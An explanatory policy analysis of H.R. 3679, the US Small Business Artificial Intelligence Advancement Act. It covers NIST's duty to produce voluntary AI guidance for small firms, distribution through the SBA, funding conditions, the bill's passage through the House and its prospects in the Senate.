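# The Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (H.R. 3679)

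## What is the bill, and which agencies would carry it out?

On 23 February 2026 the US House of Representatives passed H.R. 3679, the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement and standards agency, to write or collect voluntary guidance that helps small businesses understand and adopt AI. NIST would work with the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that backs loans and funds advice for small firms, to distribute the guidance.

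The bill is not law. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 24 February 2026. In August 2026, *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*, a page on the advocacy site Modern Action, still showed it there with no vote scheduled.

Representative Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, sponsored the bill, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, cosponsored it. Collins told the House that small businesses often lack the know-how or money to adopt AI, according to the Congressional Record's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (2026), which prints the debate and the text the House passed. IEDC's *U.S. House Passes Small Business AI Advancement Act* (2026), a summary for economic development officials, also lists concerns about cybersecurity and data privacy as barriers. The bill places duties only on the government, which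 would provide guidance that businesses could choose whether to follow. It offers firms no grants, loans or tax relief.

### NIST and voluntary guidance

NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its core work is still measurement, such as calibrating instruments and selling reference materials. These are samples of certified composition that laboratories use to check their equipment. NIST also publishes technical guidance, and its Cybersecurity Framework is probably the best known.

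Congress has not given NIST the power to make binding rules for businesses that use AI or to punish those that break them. Section 22A of the NIST Act (15 U.S.C. 278h-1) governs NIST's work on AI. It requires NIST to advance guidelines and methods for AI, support technical standards for trustworthy systems and for bias testing, and take part in the organizations that write standards. NIST may also do measurement research, produce datasets and set up testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems. Section 22A does not let NIST license products, inspect companies or fine them. Other parts of government hold those powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue a company over deceptive claims about its AI product, whether or not the company has followed NIST's advice.

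Congress created Section 22A through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as one division of a much larger statute, Public Law 116-283, according to an editorial note in the U.S. Code (2024). Congress added the provision on testbeds in 2022. H.R. 3679 would insert a further subsection aimed at getting small businesses to understand and use AI systems, and it would be the first part of Section 22A to mention these firms. This would shift the section's emphasis somewhat, since the existing text is mostly about making AI systems trustworthy.

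The best-known product of Section 22A is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Congress gave NIST two years to work on it with other public and private organizations. The framework had to cover how to develop trustworthy systems, how to assess them and how to reduce their risks. It also had to define common terms such as "explainability" and "robustness", include case studies, and avoid requiring any specific product. NIST published the first version in January 2023. It groups its advice under four functions:

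- *Govern*: set policies and decide who is responsible for AI.
- *Map*: work out what a system is for and whom it could affect.
- *Measure*: test and track the risks.
- *Manage*: decide what to do about them.

As one part of "govern," an organization that follows the framework keeps an inventory of the AI systems it uses and gives the riskier ones more attention. A dental practice's inventory might include a chatbot that books appointments, software that flags possible decay on X-rays, and a transcription tool that writes up the dentist's notes. A useful inventory would also show who is responsible for each tool and what patient data goes into it. Making the list takes little effort, and the owner may discover, for example, that the receptionist has been pasting patients' messages into a free chatbot.

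The document would be "voluntary" in that no private firm would be legally required to adopt it. NIST typically circulates drafts, takes comments from companies and researchers, and then publishes a final version. But others can build on what NIST publishes. A bill posted by the federal technology news outlet FedScoop (2026) would have NIST write standards and guidelines for federal agencies' own AI, consistent with the framework. An August 2025 amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2025) refers to the framework by its document number, NIST AI 100-1, in provisions on how agencies acquire AI. A private customer can go further and write a NIST document into a supply contract, which leaves a small supplier that depends on that customer with little practical choice about following it. H.R. 3679 would not itself create this pressure.

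### The SBA and its resource partners

NIST's usual readers are engineers, security staff and members of standards committees, while the SBA deals with business owners. Congress created the SBA in 1953, and most of its financial work is guaranteeing part of the loans that banks make to small firms, lending after disasters, and helping small firms win federal contracts.

The SBA also pays for business advice, mostly through outside organizations it calls resource partners. Small Business Development Centers, many of them at universities and community colleges, offer free one-to-one advice and inexpensive courses. Women's Business Centers do similar work, mainly for women who own or want to start a firm. SCORE is a nonprofit network of volunteer mentors, many of them retired executives and former business owners. *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools* (2026),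 a Senate Commerce Committee press release about a rival bill, also lists centers for veterans and the APEX Accelerators, which help firms sell to the government, as resource partners.

H.R. 3679 would get NIST's guidance to owners mainly through these networks. For example, NIST might publish a short guide to choosing a customer-service chatbot, and the SBA would help get it to the partners. An adviser at a development center could then use it with a bakery owner who had come in to talk about a loan. One advantage is that the advisers already have owners' attention, which NIST mostly lacks outside manufacturing, where the NIST-supported Manufacturing Extension Partnership runs its own network of advice centers. But many owners never visit a resource partner, and they would have to find the guidance some other way.

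### Which firms count as small, and how many there are

The bill covers any "small business concern" as defined in section 3 of the Small Business Act. The firm must be independently owned and operated, must not dominate its field, and must fall below a size limit that the SBA sets for each industry. For manufacturers, the limit is generally between 500 and 1,500 employees. For most shops and service firms, it is based on average annual revenue. A factory with several hundred workers and a freelance bookkeeper can therefore both qualify.

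Supporters of federal help with AI give two different totals for small businesses. The House Science Committee's one-page summary of the bill, *H.R. 3679, the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*, lists 34,752,434 firms with about 59 million employees. In the Senate Commerce Committee release, Senator Maria Cantwell cites 36.2 million firms and 62.3 million employees, figures credited to the SBA's research arm, the Office of Advocacy. The two sets look like successive editions of the same count, because the second has about 4 percent more firms and 5 to 6 percent more employees, while small businesses' share of workers is about 46 percent in both.

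The figure of 59 million is 45.9 percent of roughly 129 million, which is about the number of private-sector employees and excludes government workers. Cantwell's "private workforce" therefore describes the share better than the one-pager's "American workers" or Collins's "the workforce". The Office of Advocacy also generally counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 500 employees, a simpler test than the SBA's industry limits, so its totals are a good but inexact estimate of the number of firms the bill would cover.

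Most of these firms have no employees. The 36.2 million firms employ 62.3 million people, an average of only 1.7 each, because roughly four in five of them, close to 30 million, are freelancers, sole traders, people with a side business and the like who employ no one. The remaining seven million or so employ about nine people each on average, and they account for the entire 46 percent. Supporters like to cite the number of firms alongside the share of employees, but the two figures describe largely different groups of businesses.

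NIST would have to write for firms with very different needs. A sole trader who uses a chatbot to draft invoices and answer emails needs to know whether the service keeps client data and how to catch a wrong figure before it goes out. A 200-person manufacturer that wants cameras and software to spot defective parts must work out how to test the system before the production line relies on it, what to demand from the vendor, who may approve new tools, and what to tell the inspectors whose jobs will change. Guidance written for one of these firms would not help the other much. The bill requires guidance that a wide range of firms can use, along with case studies from businesses of different sizes, and leaves NIST to decide how to divide its effort among them.

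### The money and the remaining steps

Passing the bill would not by itself fund this work. Congress separates *authorization*, a law that lets or orders an agency to do something, from *appropriation*, a law that provides the money. An authorization often names a sum, but only as an amount Congress may provide later. Section 22A, for example, authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, or about $391 million over the five years. The amount NIST could spend depended on the appropriations acts.

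The list of authorized sums stops at fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. H.R. 3679 would reletter the subsection that contains the list but add no further years to it. The bill also specifies no sum of its own, and it makes NIST's duty to produce and distribute the guidance "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress can still fund the work, as it regularly does for programs whose authorizations have expired, but NIST would have to find the money in its general funding or wait for Congress to provide more.

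Carrying out H.R. 3679 need not cost much. In 2024 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, reviewed H.R. 9466, a different bill that would have had NIST develop voluntary guidelines for building and assessing AI systems. CBO (2024) expected the work to require one employee and cost $270,000 in the first year and $1 million over 2025–2029. The money would be spent only if Congress appropriated it. H.R. 3679 would probably cost somewhat more if NIST took the case studies and the work with the SBA seriously, but the estimate gives a rough sense of scale.

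Congress Docket's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*, an unofficial bill tracker, lists the steps that remain before the bill becomes law: Senate passage, the resolution of any differences between the chambers, and the president's signature. Normally the Commerce Committee would first vote to send the bill to the full Senate. If the Senate then changed the text, the House would have to accept the changes or negotiate a common version. The president could sign or veto the result, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress could also put the bill's text into a larger bill that is likely to pass, as it did with Section 22A, which became law as part of the annual defense authorization act. Either way, Congress would have to finish before its current two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, when all pending bills lapse.

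## What would the bill require NIST to do?

The bill would add a subsection with six numbered paragraphs to Section 22A. The version the House passed assigns the duties to NIST's director. Some are mandatory, but much is left to the director's judgment.

| Paragraph | What NIST must do | What NIST may decide |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Resources | Develop or identify AI resources for small businesses and distribute them, if money is available | Which kinds to offer, and whether to write new ones |
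| (2) Requirements | Make sure the resources meet six requirements | How to meet them |
| (3) Review | Review the resources within two years of enactment, and at least every two years after that | Whether to change anything |
| (4) Distribution | Coordinate with the SBA on getting the resources out through its resource partners | What the coordination consists of |
| (5) Voluntary use | Treat use of the resources as voluntary | Nothing |
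| (6) Report | Report to two congressional committees within four years | Which feedback is relevant, and what to recommend |

### "Develop or identify"

NIST's main duty would be to "develop or identify, and disseminate" resources. Because of the "or", NIST would not have to write anything new and could instead distribute material that it or another agency has already published. Supporters tend to describe a bigger job. The House Science Committee's one-page summary mentions only developing resources, and Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also mentioned only that when he presented the bill on the House floor.

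NIST would also choose what form the resources take. Under the bill, they "may include" technical standards, best practices, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), methodologies, procedures and processes. IEDC's summary wrongly lists best practices and benchmarks as required parts of NIST's guidance. Case studies, however, are required, because they appear separately among the bill's six requirements.

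Those requirements set a minimum for what NIST must do. They apply to material that NIST identifies as well as material it writes, so a page of links to documents for engineers would probably fall short. It is unclear whether each resource must meet all six requirements or NIST may judge the collection as a whole. Judging the collection seems more sensible, because some resources, such as a benchmark for transcription software, can hardly contain case studies.

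The bill would allow NIST to do as little as gather some existing guides, add a few short case studies and an introduction, and send the package to the SBA. It would also allow NIST to write guides for a dozen trades, test them with owners and revise them every few months. If NIST did only the minimum, most owners would probably notice little difference from having no law.

The director would do this work "in carrying out subsection (a)", the part of Section 22A that sets NIST's AI mission. That mission includes reducing risks, so NIST would have good grounds for telling a business when not to use AI, even though House members mostly talked about getting more businesses to use it.

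### The six requirements

The resources must be "generally applicable and usable by a wide range" of small businesses and must include case studies from businesses of different sizes and types. General advice tends to lack detail, which NIST could add through the case studies. The bill sets no minimum number of case studies. It also does not single out any industry or region, although rural and underserved areas have particular trouble adopting AI, according to the committee's summary.

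The bill would also require NIST to promote basic understanding of AI and help firms find and adopt "proper use cases". It does not define "proper", so NIST would have to make some difficult judgments. For example, a 15-person company could use AI to rank job applicants, but it would hire too few people to tell whether the rankings were biased. NIST might call that use improper, call it proper under certain conditions, or not address it.

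The resources must be technology-neutral, meaning they should not favor one vendor or technical approach. They must also be relevant to technology that is available to small businesses and suitable for them. The committee's summary describes this as advice that firms can follow with readily accessible tools, so a guide that assumes a company will train its own model would not fit that description. Neutral guidance may not satisfy the many owners who want to know which product to buy, since it could give them only the questions to ask each vendor.

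The requirement on international voluntary standards includes the words "as applicable", so NIST could set it aside where no suitable standard exists. An obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. It describes how an organization should manage AI, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and how to audit the results. But ISO charges for copies, and few small firms have the compliance staff to work through the standard, so NIST would have to summarize it in simpler terms. Under the same requirement, the guidance would also have to be consistent with the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, a law meant to move technology from federal laboratories into commercial use, but this would probably make little difference to its content.

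Finally, the resources must recommend and refer to existing federal educational material. The bill names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its privacy and cybersecurity frameworks, and the activities of a national cybersecurity education program. An "identify" approach would meet this requirement more easily than the others, since the material already exists.

### An illustration: a ten-person accounting firm

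The following example uses an imaginary ten-person accounting firm that prepares tax returns and keeps the books for local shops. It illustrates one guide that would meet all six requirements, but NIST could satisfy the bill in other ways.

The guide might be for any small office that handles confidential papers, so that a law practice or an insurance agency could use it too. It would open with a page on how a chatbot produces text and why it can confidently state a wrong tax threshold. Then it would sort common tasks by how well they suit AI. Drafting a reminder to a client who has not sent in receipts is a good use, because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to spot. Sorting bank transactions into categories is reasonable if someone checks a sample. Filing a return that no accountant has read is a bad idea, and so is pasting Social Security numbers into a free chatbot.

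Case studies would show how other businesses have fared with AI. Separate studies might follow a bookkeeper who works alone, a firm of about ten people and a 150-person practice, with perhaps a property manager or a garage for contrast. To be useful, they would need to give costs, hours saved and errors found, and at least one should describe a tool that the business gave up on.

The guide would give the firm questions to ask any vendor, without naming products, such as whether the vendor trains its models on customers' data, how long it keeps uploaded files, and whether the firm can delete them. It could also suggest that, before relying on a tool that reads receipts, the firm test it on 50 receipts that staff have already entered by hand and compare the results. If the tool got two wrong, its error rate would be 4 percent, or about 24 wrong entries in a month with 600 receipts. The partners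 could then decide whether checking for errors takes less time than typing everything in. The guide should mention that a sample of 50 gives only a rough error rate.

The guide could borrow a one-page routine from the international standard, in which the firm names one person responsible for AI, lists the tools it uses and reviews the list every few months. The guide would end with links to the NIST frameworks and to free cybersecurity training.

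Even a good general guide for small offices might omit a legal risk that accountants face. Under section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code, a tax preparer who knowingly or recklessly discloses a client's return information without authorization commits a crime. Uploading a return to the wrong AI service could be such a disclosure. NIST could add a page for tax preparers, but the bill would not require one.

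### Distribution and voluntary use

Paragraph (4) would require NIST to coordinate with the head of the SBA, but it puts no duty on the resource partners, so a development center could choose not to use the guidance. The paragraph's heading refers to "training resources", but the text does not mention training, and neither agency would have to teach the advisers about AI. The bill also does not mention the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, NIST's own program for reaching small manufacturers, though NIST would be free to use it.

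Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told the House in support of the bill that it would build on NIST's Small Business Cybersecurity Corner, which offers security advice to small firms, according to the Congressional Record. The program would be a natural model, but the bill does not name it, so NIST could start from something else.

The bill also would not require NIST to consult small businesses before writing or choosing the resources. By contrast, the law required NIST to work with other public and private organizations on the AI Risk Management Framework. H.R. 3679 mentions feedback only in the paragraph on the report to Congress, and NIST may have been distributing the guidance for years by the time it reports.

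Use of the resources is voluntary under paragraph (5). The bill would not make businesses liable for ignoring them or give legal protection to businesses that follow them. It would also leave state AI laws unchanged.

The bill would place no new duties on the companies that build AI systems. They would not have to share test results with NIST, explain to small customers what happens to their data, or fix faults identified in the case studies. A business owner following the guidance could ask a vendor the right questions and get no answers. A large customer might be able to insist on answers, but a ten-person firm usually has to accept the standard terms or look for another product.

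### The timetable

All the deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. Suppose the president signed it on 31 December 2026, close to the end of the current Congress. The latest dates would be:

- 31 December 2028 for the first review.
- 31 December 2030 for the second review, and for the report to Congress.
- 31 December 2032 for the third review, with another at least every two years after that.

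NIST could finish the first review sooner. If it did so on 30 June 2028, the most natural reading of the bill is that the second would be due two years later, by 30 June 2030.

The bill sets no deadline for producing the resources. The timing of the first review implies that NIST should have something to review by the end of 2028, but this is an inference. Congress did set deadlines elsewhere in Section 22A. According to the U.S. Code, it gave NIST one year each to produce guidance on sharing data and best practices for documenting datasets. If NIST took nearly two years to publish its first guide for small businesses, the first review could be little more than a formality.

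The report would have to describe how NIST developed, identified and distributed the resources, and how people used them. It would also have to list the resources and any updates, include relevant feedback from those who received or distributed them, and recommend further steps to Congress. The second review could be due on the same day as the report, so NIST would need to finish the review some months earlier for the report to cover it in any detail. The bill requires only one report, so Congress would have to request any information about what happened after 2030.

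The bill sets no measure of success. Babin told the House that the bill would increase the use of AI, but NIST would not have to find out whether it did. NIST might meet the requirement to report on use with a count of downloads and some comments from advisers. To learn more, it would need to ask businesses what they did differently, and ideally compare them with similar businesses that never saw the guidance. Such a comparison is much easier to plan before the guidance goes out, when NIST can still send it to some areas first.

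### Is a two-year cycle too slow?

Two years between reviews is a long time in AI. In the floor debate, Subramanyam described AI as moving from simple automation to agents, systems that could deal with customers, handle sensitive data and make decisions. A July 2024 predecessor of the bill also called for reviews every two years, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals.

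A shift like that can make advice outdated even if it was sensible when NIST published it. Suppose a guide from early 2027 tells owners to read every email the AI drafts before sending it. By the end of 2028, the same owner might have an agent that answers customers and issues refunds on its own, leaving no draft to read. The owner would then need advice on spending limits, which accounts the agent can open, and how to undo its actions.

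Supporters can fairly reply that two years is a minimum. The bill requires a review "not less frequently than" every two years, so NIST could revise a guide a week after publishing it. Existing law is looser and requires NIST to update the AI Risk Management Framework only "periodically". General principles also last longer than advice on products. Testing a tool before relying on it and knowing where client data goes make sense for both chatbots and agents. Instructions for a particular product's privacy settings might be out of date within weeks, but the requirement of technology neutrality should keep most of them out of the guides.

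The reply is right about the law, but I would not count on it in practice, because agencies with many duties and little money often don't do a task until it is due.

The bill would require NIST to review the resources every two years. IEDC's summary includes updates on the same schedule, but the director could review an outdated guide, decide that no change is appropriate, and still comply.

The case studies would probably become outdated fastest, because they describe how particular businesses used the tools available at the time. NIST could keep the principles in a stable guide and replace the case studies as they become outdated. This would work well enough, but NIST would have to update them more often than the bill requires.

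### The funding condition

The words "subject to the availability of appropriations" appear only in paragraph (1), but nearly all of NIST's other duties depend on that paragraph. Without funding, NIST could decline to produce any resources, and then it would have nothing to review or distribute. The report may be an exception because paragraph (6) has no such condition. Read literally, that paragraph would require NIST to report to Congress after four years even if it had no resources to list.

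The current subsection (h), which lists authorized sums through fiscal 2025, would become subsection (i). FindLaw's online copy of the section, *15 U.S.C. § 278h-1*, lists no sums for later years.

The lapse affects the authorized sums but leaves NIST's duties in place. A separate provision, in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 18937*, requires the director to continue supporting AI development and to carry out the activities of the 2020 AI initiative law. The old list also covers money "to carry out this section", which would include the small-business work. If Congress added new years to the list, the sums would cover this work without any further change to H.R. 3679. NIST would still have to decide how much of the money to spend on it.

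### What changed between the versions

The House passed almost exactly the text that Collins and Stevens had introduced on 3 June 2025. The only difference in the provisions is in the requirement to refer to existing federal material. The print of the committee's version, dated 20 February 2026, replaces everything after the opening formula, but committees often make small changes this way.

The original bill named the AI Risk Management Framework and the cybersecurity education program. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 3679* (2025), proposed by Illinois Democrat Bill Foster and agreed to by voice vote, added NIST's privacy and cybersecurity frameworks. NIST could have referred to these frameworks anyway, but the amended bill would require it to. This is a modest improvement for the accounting firm, since its most serious AI problem may well be an ordinary leak of client data.

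The House Science Committee's record of the session also lists, under Foster's amendment, a ban on the SBA restricting NIST's resources, but neither the posted amendment nor the text the House passed contains one. The line may be left over from an earlier draft. NIST could still put the guidance on its own website without the ban, because the bill gives the SBA no power to veto what NIST publishes. But the SBA has considerable influence over the partners it funds, and it could give the guidance a low priority without formally restricting anything.

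## How did the bill pass the House, and can it still become law?

The House passed H.R. 3679 without visible opposition, but the Senate has apparently taken no action on it since February 2026. This Congress ends in about four weeks, so the bill will probably lapse, as an earlier version did two years ago.

### The 2024 version

Collins and Stevens first introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, in the previous Congress, as H.R. 9197. The House Science Committee took it up on 11 September along with eight other AI bills. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript of the session, in which nobody spoke against the bill. Collins told the committee that private investors had put $335 billion into AI over ten years, and argued that the benefits should reach all Americans. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who then chaired the committee,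 stressed that none of the nine bills would impose regulations. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a nonpartisan think tank, endorsed H.R. 9197 and two of the others.

The committee made one change, adopting by voice vote a proposal from Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, to include the Manufacturing Extension Partnership so its centers could help small manufacturers understand and adopt AI. Collins and Stevens left the provision out when they reintroduced the bill in 2025, perhaps to avoid a dispute, since the Trump administration was by then trying to end federal funding for the partnership.

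The committee approved H.R. 9197 about eight weeks before a presidential election, which left little time for a floor vote. The American Institute of Physics tracking page, *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2024*, lists no action after that approval. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

### From introduction to House passage

The second attempt went further:

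- **3 June 2025:** Collins and Stevens introduced H.R. 3679.
- **11 June 2025:** The House Science Committee approved it 35–0, with Foster's amendment.
- **20 February 2026:** The committee filed its written report, H. Rept. 119-503.
- **23 February 2026:** The House passed the bill by voice vote under suspension of the rules.
- **24 February 2026:** The Senate received the bill and referred it to the Commerce Committee.

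The committee approved the bill in eight days, probably because many members knew the text from 2024. It then waited more than eight months to file its report. Committees often hold a report until House leaders are ready to schedule a vote, and the House voted on this bill three days after the filing.

The 35–0 vote shows that the bill was uncontroversial but is weak evidence that members were enthusiastic about it. According to the House Science Committee, members also approved three other bills that day, on wildfires, cryptography and coastal fog, with no votes against.

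The bill has four cosponsors, all Democrats, according to AIP's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2025*. The committee's print of the bill names them as Stevens, Laura Gillen of New York, Eugene Vindman of Virginia and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Collins was therefore the only Republican to put his name on the bill. This is probably weak evidence of what Republicans thought of it, since Republicans on the committee voted for it and Babin, their chairman, brought it to the floor.

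### What the voice vote shows

The House usually uses suspension of the rules for bills that leaders expect to pass easily. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments, but the bill needs support from two-thirds of the members voting instead of a simple majority. If all 435 members voted, that would be 290 votes.

In a voice vote, the presiding officer asks those in favor to call out, then those against, and judges which side won. The clerk records no names or totals. A member who disagrees with the outcome can ask for a recorded vote, which one-fifth of those present must support. A member can also object that too few members are present to do business, which usually leads to a recorded vote. Nobody did either when the House voted on H.R. 3679.

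The voice vote shows that no member in the chamber cared enough about stopping the bill to force a count, but it is much weaker evidence of how many members supported it. The House voted on a Monday afternoon, when many members are usually still on their way to Washington, and some of those absent might have voted no. Calling House passage unanimous would therefore be wrong, and the press release from Stevens's office, *House Passes Rep. Stevens' Bipartisan Bill to Help Small Businesses* (2026), uses that word only for the committee vote. The 35 votes in committee, from 8 percent of the House, are the only recorded count of support for the bill.

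Voice votes also save time once the two parties have settled their differences in private. At the 2024 session, Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said members had worked hard to agree on every bill and amendment. She asked for short statements and hoped to pass most of the bills by voice, according to Hendrix's transcript. Any arguments about the text probably took place among staff before the public meeting.

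### The floor debate

Three members spoke, all in favor. Babin controlled 20 minutes for the Republicans and Subramanyam 20 for the Democrats. An opponent could have claimed half the time, but none did. The remarks printed in the Congressional Record total fewer than 1,000 words, which would take well under ten minutes to read aloud.

Babin presented the bill as part of the competition with China. He argued that large American companies were already investing in AI, while many small businesses lacked the expertise and capital to make full use of it. He wanted small businesses to help the country compete with the Chinese Communist Party "across every dimension of the AI race". The bill is only loosely connected to that goal. The American economy would gain something if a few hundred thousand small firms became slightly more productive, but a guide for dental practices would not affect competition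 over advanced chips or the most capable models.

Subramanyam also told the House that small companies lack "the millions of dollars" and the teams of consultants that larger ones can afford. Collins made a similar point and added that small businesses produce nearly 43 percent of US economic output. Good free guidance under the bill could save owners from paying consultants for basic advice, but the bill offers firms no money.

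Only Subramanyam spoke about risk, arguing that the spread of AI agents was making privacy and cybersecurity more important. Babin and Collins spoke only about getting more businesses to use AI. In her press release, Stevens similarly to Subramanyam promised guidance that would let firms grow "without unnecessary risk".

The two parties thus supported the same text for somewhat different reasons, which they could do because the bill lets NIST decide how to balance adoption and caution. NIST's director could comply with a guide meant mainly to speed up adoption or with a quite different one meant mainly to prevent data leaks.

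### Were there any doubts?

No organized opposition to the bill is apparent. The committee's leaders from both parties praised its passage in House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairman Babin, Ranking Member Lofgren Applaud House Passage* (2026). The closest thing to a reservation came after the 2024 session, when Lofgren said that "not every single bill" of the nine the committee passed was perfect. She did not single out H.R. 9197, according to the House Science Committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*.

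The lack of opposition is weak evidence of the bill's merits, because Congress seems to have examined them very little. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3679 (119th) Congressional Activities*, a tracking page, lists no hearing on the bill and no analysis of it from the Congressional Research Service, which advises members on policy. In the floor debate, nobody asked whether NIST had the staff for the work, how many owners would read the guidance, or what would happen if Congress provided no money.

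Members have few reasons to object to a cheap, voluntary program. A member who thought the guidance would be useless would gain little by saying so, and might have to explain a vote against small businesses.

### The bill in the Senate

The bill was still with the Commerce Committee in August and was not on the agenda for the committee's 16 September meeting to vote on bills. Neither the committee nor the full Senate appears to have acted on it since.

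The most likely explanation is that the bill is a low priority. The Commerce Committee also handles aviation, telecommunications, shipping and consumer protection, and a year's delay in guidance for small businesses would do little harm. Another possible obstacle is a separate bill on AI for small businesses from Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican on the committee. They have no obvious reason to oppose H.R. 3679, but they may prefer to focus on their own bill or combine the two.

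### The remaining routes

The committee could still approve the bill and send it to the full Senate in the ordinary way. But if even one senator objected, leaders might need several days and 60 votes to end debate. They are very unlikely to spend that much time on this bill in December, which leaves four faster routes.

**Unanimous consent** is the simplest route. Party leaders first ask every senator's office whether anyone objects to the bill. If no one does, a senator can ask on the floor to take the bill from the Commerce Committee and pass it at once, which can take less than a minute. The Senate passes many minor bills this way at the end of a Congress.

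A single senator can block the request by objecting, even for reasons unrelated to the bill. A senator might oppose new federal programs in general or want something else in return. The Senate would also do best to leave the text unchanged, because adding even one sentence, such as a mention of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, would send the bill back to the House.

If Congress passes the bill by 3 January, the president could still sign it shortly afterwards. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Normally, a bill becomes law if the president does neither in that time. But if Congress has adjourned and the president cannot return the bill, it fails unless signed, which is known as a pocket veto. So a bill passed in the last days of December would need the president's signature.

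H.R. 3679 could become law as part of the annual defense authorization act. Congress passes this act every year, usually in December, and members often add unrelated provisions because they are confident it will become law. Congress created Section 22A this way. By custom, the negotiators want agreement from the leaders of the committees responsible for an outside provision. For H.R. 3679, these are the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. The two House leaders, Babin and Lofgren, already support the bill, so agreement would depend on the two senators. Timing is a bigger problem, because negotiators typically settle most of the text by early December.

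Congress could attach H.R. 3679 to a government spending bill. House and Senate rules discourage new policy in such bills, but both chambers often waive those rules for large year-end packages.

Appropriators could also take the simpler step of giving NIST money and asking it, in the explanatory statement that accompanies the spending bill, to write AI guidance for small businesses. Such statements generally are not legally binding, but agencies usually follow them because they need the same committees to fund them the next year. NIST would then do much of the work even if H.R. 3679 did not become law. However, it would have no permanent duty to review the guidance every two years, and Congress could drop the request at any time.

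If Congress added H.R. 3679 to a larger package with disputed AI provisions, the bill would have to wait until members had settled those disputes. Members have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, but few have moved quickly. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits, which is a much more contentious subject than guidance for small businesses.

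Together, these routes probably give the bill less than a one in ten chance of becoming law before it lapses. Most of that chance comes from unanimous consent and a year-end package, since both can be quick and neither requires senators to care much about the bill.

### Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act

A larger bill already contains most of H.R. 3679. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helped lead the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024, drew up the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a draft of nearly 200 pages dated 21 April. Its Section 411 would add almost the same small-business subsection to Section 22A.

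| Provision | H.R. 3679 as introduced | H.R. 3679 as passed by the House | Lieu's section 411 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's main duty depends on available funds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guidance must refer to the AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance must refer to NIST's privacy and cybersecurity frameworks | No | Yes | No |
| NIST must review the guidance every two years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
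| NIST must report to Congress within four years | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lieu's draft came two months after the House vote, but its section 411 leaves out the two frameworks that Foster had added. The drafters may have worked from an older text, perhaps the 2024 bill.

The missing funding condition matters more. Under section 411, the director "shall" develop or identify the guidance whether or not Congress provides money for it. The section authorizes no sum of its own, and NIST could not spend money that Congress had not appropriated, so the guidance would have to compete with other work for NIST's general research and services funding. Section 101, which would write NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, does depend on appropriations, and it authorizes $10 million for fiscal 2027. H.R. 3679 also makes its duty depend on appropriations, so a director could more easily argue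 that the duty had not yet taken effect.

Much of Lieu's Act comes from bills that Congress had already considered. It has counterparts to at least seven of the nine bills from the September 2024 committee session, including those on AI research computing, AI education and a federal center for AI standards. Combining them makes some sense, because one successful bill could enact several proposals that had stalled separately.

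But the package also has more controversial parts. It would let people sue for damages of $150,000 or more over sexually explicit deepfakes, protect AI whistleblowers, and raise penalties for fraud committed with AI. There are serious arguments for these proposals, but they give more members and companies something to oppose and more committees a claim to review the bill. H.R. 3679 passed the House partly because it had no such provisions.

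Lieu's Act has not become law, and Congress does not appear to have acted on the package as a whole. The House Science Committee has continued to take up AI proposals separately. In June 2026 it approved a bill on preparing federal data for AI training and another called the AI Security and Innovation Act, both by 29–0, according to the committee. The committee had already sent H.R. 3679 to the floor, so it had little reason to repeat its provisions in a new bill.

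### After 3 January 2027

If the Senate does not act in time, the bill will lapse despite the February vote. A member would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and both chambers would have to pass it. After the first version lapsed, Collins and Stevens took five months to reintroduce it, and the House took nearly nine more to pass it. At the same pace, the House would pass a third version in late February 2028. If that version became law in mid-2028, NIST would have until mid-2030 to complete its first review.

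The new Congress could move faster, since the text is ready and both parties have already accepted it. But the bill will need a new House sponsor because Collins and Stevens both gave up their House seats to run for the Senate in 2026. Gillen, Vindman and Gottheimer would be natural choices if they return, and any of them would probably want a Republican partner to keep the bill eligible for suspension of the rules.

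Democrats will control both chambers, which should help the bill in the House. All of its cosponsors were Democrats, and Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, has supported both versions. Republicans have less reason to block a bill that one of their members wrote and their chairman praised as a way to compete with China.

The Senate is harder to predict. Cantwell, who wrote a competing bill, is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, which would make her the senator best placed to move H.R. 3679. She could let the House bill through as a modest first step, but she would more likely start from her own bill and add the parts of the House bill she liked.

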